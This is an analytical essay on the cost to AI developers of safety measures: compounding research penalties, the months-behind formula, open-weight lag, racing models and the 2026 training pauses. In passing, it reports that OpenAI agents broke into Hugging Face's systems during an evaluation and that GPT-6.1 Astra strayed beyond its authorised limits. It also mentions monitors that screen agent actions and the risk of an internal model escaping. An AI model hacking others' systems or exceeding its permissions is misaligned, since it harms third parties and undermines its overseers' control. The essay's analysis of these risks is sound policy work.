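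Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have some legal force in the United States, because judges deciding whether a company was negligent ask what a reasonable company would have done, not just what its competitors did. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not having a working radio receiver, even though most tugboats didn't have one, because a radio cost so little compared with the lost cargo. After an AI accident, a victim's lawyers could note that six leading companies had called for outside audits and ask why the defendant hadn't paid for one.

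## What does it cost to fall behind when AI speeds up its own development?

At the pace of progress in 2026, a developer is about four months behind a rival if its safer model can only handle tasks half as long as the rival's can. If the developer also uses the weaker model for its own research, the gap can grow, although current estimates suggest it would eventually level off. Leading companies paused training and held back a model in 2026, but the pauses whose length they disclosed lasted only weeks, so they are weak evidence that a company would accept a large, lasting loss.

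### How a capability penalty can compound

Paying for a scrubber doesn't make a company slower at designing its next factory. AI developers, however, increasingly use their own models to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods. If a safety measure makes this year's model worse at research, next year's model may be less capable than it would have been, and therefore worse at research too.

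This happens only if the safety measure slows research. A filter that blocks questions about chemical weapons doesn't slow down a model that is writing training software. Giving up agency would slow research, because a model that only answers questions can't run experiments overnight as an agent can.

A developer could sell the safer model and keep an unrestricted one for its own research. The safer model's capability penalty would then slow research only by reducing sales, which would leave less money for chips. But the unrestricted model can do damage inside the company or escape from it. In July 2026, during an evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

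Supervising the research agents may slow AI development much less than weakening them would. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Anthropic screened every action before an agent carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Blocking so few decisions is a tiny capability penalty if the monitor catches the actions it needs to block.

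### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale behind the estimate, which runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works without any human. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls leading, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none was at AL5.

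Anthropic produced these figures from its own Slack messages and other records, and used its own models to do the rating. The index also measures who does the work, not how much faster it goes. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't believe the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

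METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has questioned how Anthropic reaches such judgments. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines an earlier Risk Report covering models up to Claude Opus 4.6. METR points out that people find it hard to accurately answer surveys about their own productivity. It also thinks Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

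Research can speed up much less than the tasks AI performs, because people still have to do the rest. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If AI makes half of a project ten times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. With a safer model that makes the first half only five times faster, the project would go about 8 percent slower than with the original AI.

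The same penalty would slow the project more if AI did most of the work. If AI did 95 percent of it, switching from the tenfold model to the fivefold one would slow the whole project by 40 percent. A capability penalty that a developer barely notices today could therefore slow its research substantially as it automates more of the work, even if the penalty stays the same size.

### Would the gap keep growing?

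Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and chips for training. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. Their test follows a small improvement around a loop:

1. A developer does 1 percent more research. In the long run this makes its methods about 1 percent more efficient, meaning that it needs less computing to reach a given level of capability.
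2. That adds about 0.065 points to its model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.
3. The better model increases the amount of research the developer can do. If each index point adds 15 percent, then 0.065 points add another 1 percent, and the loop sustains itself.

The 15 percent threshold is hard to meet. Anthropic would have to become 15 percent more productive at research just by switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which scores one index point higher.

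Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point rise in a model's score has raised productivity by about 9 percent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than a model from February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, which is roughly a 9 percent gain compounded 16 times. The researchers think fourfold is very likely too high, so the true gain per point is probably below 9 percent.

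Their model also gives an estimate of how far a penalty would compound. At 9 percent per point, each loss causes a further loss about 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large as the original, and so on, with the total approaching 2.5 times the original loss. If a safer design scored 2 points lower, its developer would fall further behind until the gap leveled off at about 5 points. At 12 percent per point, the gap would reach about 9 points. At or above the threshold, it would grow without limit.

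These calculations assume that the feedback stays equally strong, but Cunningham and colleagues think it has been getting stronger. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall in progress unlikely because it has seen no sign of one.

But the feedback could also weaken. Developing new training methods takes computing power for experiments, good data and human judgment about what to try, and a shortage of any of these would limit what better models could contribute. AI might also improve at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as speeding up code, without improving much at anything else. A developer that fell behind on those tasks would score below its rivals on some tests but might not lose many customers.

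Forecasters surveyed in August 2025 thought a large acceleration was possible but unlikely. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective computing, which combines chips and better methods, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records of prediction, gave a median of 8 percent. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if an acceleration does happen, small differences in skill between companies could become large differences in capability.

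### Turning a penalty into months

One way to compare a capability penalty with an ordinary delay is to ask how long ago the best model was as weak as the safer one. METR measures a model by the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that it completes half the time. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says this length has been doubling roughly every four months. If progress continues at a steady pace,

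months behind = doubling time × log₂(1 / (1 − penalty))

where the penalty is the fraction of task length that the safer model gives up. METR's longer record, from 2019 to 2025, shows a doubling about every seven months, so the table gives both rates:

| Loss of task length | Months behind if length doubles every 4 months | Months behind if length doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 1.1 |
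| 20% | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 4 | 7 |
| 75% | 8 | 14 |
| 90% | 13.3 | 23.3 |

When AI improves faster, a given capability penalty delays a developer by fewer months, but each month of delay matters more. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a 43 percent reduction in that length is enough to cause the 100-day delay that decides the race in Kokotajlo's most extreme scenario.

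The formula assumes that the safer developer improves as quickly as its rival. Suppose instead that its weaker model slows its research, so its task length doubles every 4.4 months while the rival's doubles every 4. A developer that started 1.3 months behind would be about 3.5 months behind after two years.

Studies of safety training mostly measure losses as drops in test accuracy, which can't be put directly into the formula. A model that scores 20 percent lower on a science exam may lose more or less than 20 percent of its task length. The formula also doesn't work for non-agentic AI, because a model that never acts can't finish even a short task on its own and so has no equivalent among earlier agents.

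Ordinary spending on safety seems to cause a shorter delay. Safety work took up about 6 percent of the computing Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026, according to Reuters. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's supply of AI computing grows about 3.3-fold a year. If Anthropic's computing grows at that rate, 19 days of growth would replace the amount used for safety. This is a modest compliance cost, though Anthropic's figure leaves out work that helped safety and capability equally.

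### The four-month lag of open-weight models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Under the formula, a four-month delay halves a model's task length, but Epoch measured something different, so its estimate doesn't imply that open-weight models can do tasks only half as long.

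For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the leading model wasn't clearly better on Epoch's index. Epoch allowed for uncertainty in the scores, so an open-weight model could count as having caught up with a slightly lower score. Requiring an equal or higher score would have increased the lag to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, which was higher than GPT-5, from August 2025, but lower than Gemini 3 Pro, from that November.

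The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6 to 7 months for cyber skills and about 7 months for understanding photos of furniture assembly. Epoch thinks its general estimate may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and because leading companies don't always release their best models.

Most of the lag between open-weight developers and the leading ones is unrelated to safety. Open-weight developers may have fewer chips or less money, but they can learn from models their rivals have already released and reach today's leading level a few months later. A developer that has ruled out a dangerous ability may never catch up.

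Open-weight developers have kept releasing models while several months behind the leaders, so a lag of that length evidently doesn't always drive a developer out of the market. But anyone can run and alter their models, which appeals to some customers. A company selling a safer hosted model would need some other advantage to make up for the lag.

### When can the leader afford to be careful?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so every precaution is a capability penalty. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

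A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its *enmity*. With an enmity of 1, it would dislike losing as much as it would dislike a disaster. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team's safety is

safety = lead ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the lead is 0.3, the enmity is 0.5 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To win, the rival would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, which would give it less than a 30 percent chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60 percent chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which is worth 0.3 on average. Cutting corners therefore gains it nothing. With a lead of 0.5, the leader could be completely safe.

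The leader can't count on such a lead. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two teams with an enmity of 1 have a 67 percent chance of disaster. Halving their enmity reduces the chance to 42 percent. With five teams at the same enmity of 1, the chance is 83 percent.

The risk is also lower when teams know less about capabilities. If neither of the two hostile teams knew anyone's capability, including its own, the risk would be 50 percent. By that logic, Anthropic's decision to publish how much research Claude does could make a race more dangerous. But the model of the race leaves out regulators and the public, who also need such figures to slow the race down.

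Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study how the price of computing affects safety. Each developer buys computing and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance, and safety depends on

safety = A × (computing spent on safety)^α × (performance)^(−θ)

Here A and α describe how productive safety work is, and θ is the strength of the safety tax. When θ is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe. Performance depends on computing in a similar way, with exponent β.

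Cheaper computing can therefore improve or reduce safety. If developers are identical, raising the price of computing makes them safer only when θ is greater than α/β. For instance, suppose α and β are both 0.5. If θ is 1.5, a developer that doubles its computing for both purposes lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster by 16 percent, because performance grows faster than the developer's ability to control it. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling raises those odds by 19 percent.

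A government could also subsidise one developer. If the subsidy is large enough, rivals can hardly compete with that developer, so it can concentrate on safety. The chance of disaster then falls towards zero. This assumes that winning is worth a fixed amount. A developer that wanted more performance for its own sake might spend the subsidy on performance instead of safety.

A moderate subsidy can reduce safety by intensifying the race. Even helping the more careful developer often reduces safety if it is only somewhat more careful, since its rival may take less care in order to keep up. Subsidising a much more careful developer is more reliable, but only when the winner is the only developer that can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving many numerical examples and haven't proved that the patterns always hold.

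Both papers imply that a narrow lead is dangerous, and leads were narrow in 2026. Stanford HAI (2026) found in its annual review of AI that four American companies were within 25 points of each other in March on a chess-style rating of users' preferences. With that gap, users would prefer the top company's model to the fourth's only about 53 percent of the time.

Leading AI companies test and filter their models and sometimes delay them. If Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race described this market accurately, the leader would take almost no precautions. Their model treats the race as a single contest with one prize, but real companies sell to the same customers year after year and suffer when their own products cause harm.

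### What AI companies gave up in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic changed its policy in a way that matches the racing models. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

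That summer and autumn, both Anthropic and OpenAI held back some work anyway. The details below come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and reports by Axios, the Associated Press and the Wall Street Journal:

| Company | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models before release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
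| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of this kind | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training exercises | Several weeks, announced on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | From late September, until it was confident in new safeguards |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date in the September report |

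Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI's August pause came after it discovered that its models had hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

The August pauses had a small effect compared with the penalties discussed above. If task length doubles every four months, stopping all progress for two weeks leaves it about 8 percent shorter than it would otherwise have been, and stopping for six weeks leaves it about 21 percent shorter. OpenAI stopped only part of its work, so it presumably lost less. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest training run.

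The companies also had selfish reasons to stop. An agent that breaks into another company's computers exposes its developer to lawsuits and investigations, so pausing to fix the problem is more like a product recall than a sacrifice for the public. The two rivals also paused at around the same time, so neither gave the other a chance to pull ahead. A company that adopted a weaker design alone, before anything had gone wrong, would have neither advantage.

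OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model, because of how it behaved. This is better evidence that a developer will accept a capability penalty. But OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, so its customers only missed an improvement, as the car buyers in Knittel's study did.

Company leaders seem to doubt that one developer can bear a long delay alone. In June, Anthropic called for a verifiable way to slow or pause leading AI development worldwide, according to The Next Web. In September, Amodei asked for government regulation and a broader slowdown. Altman also wanted a slower pace but argued that companies could manage it themselves, and President Trump rejected the idea of new rules, Ghaffary reports.

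A much better test of what a company can absorb would be keeping a model like GPT-6.1 Astra off the market for a year while a rival sold something clearly more capable.
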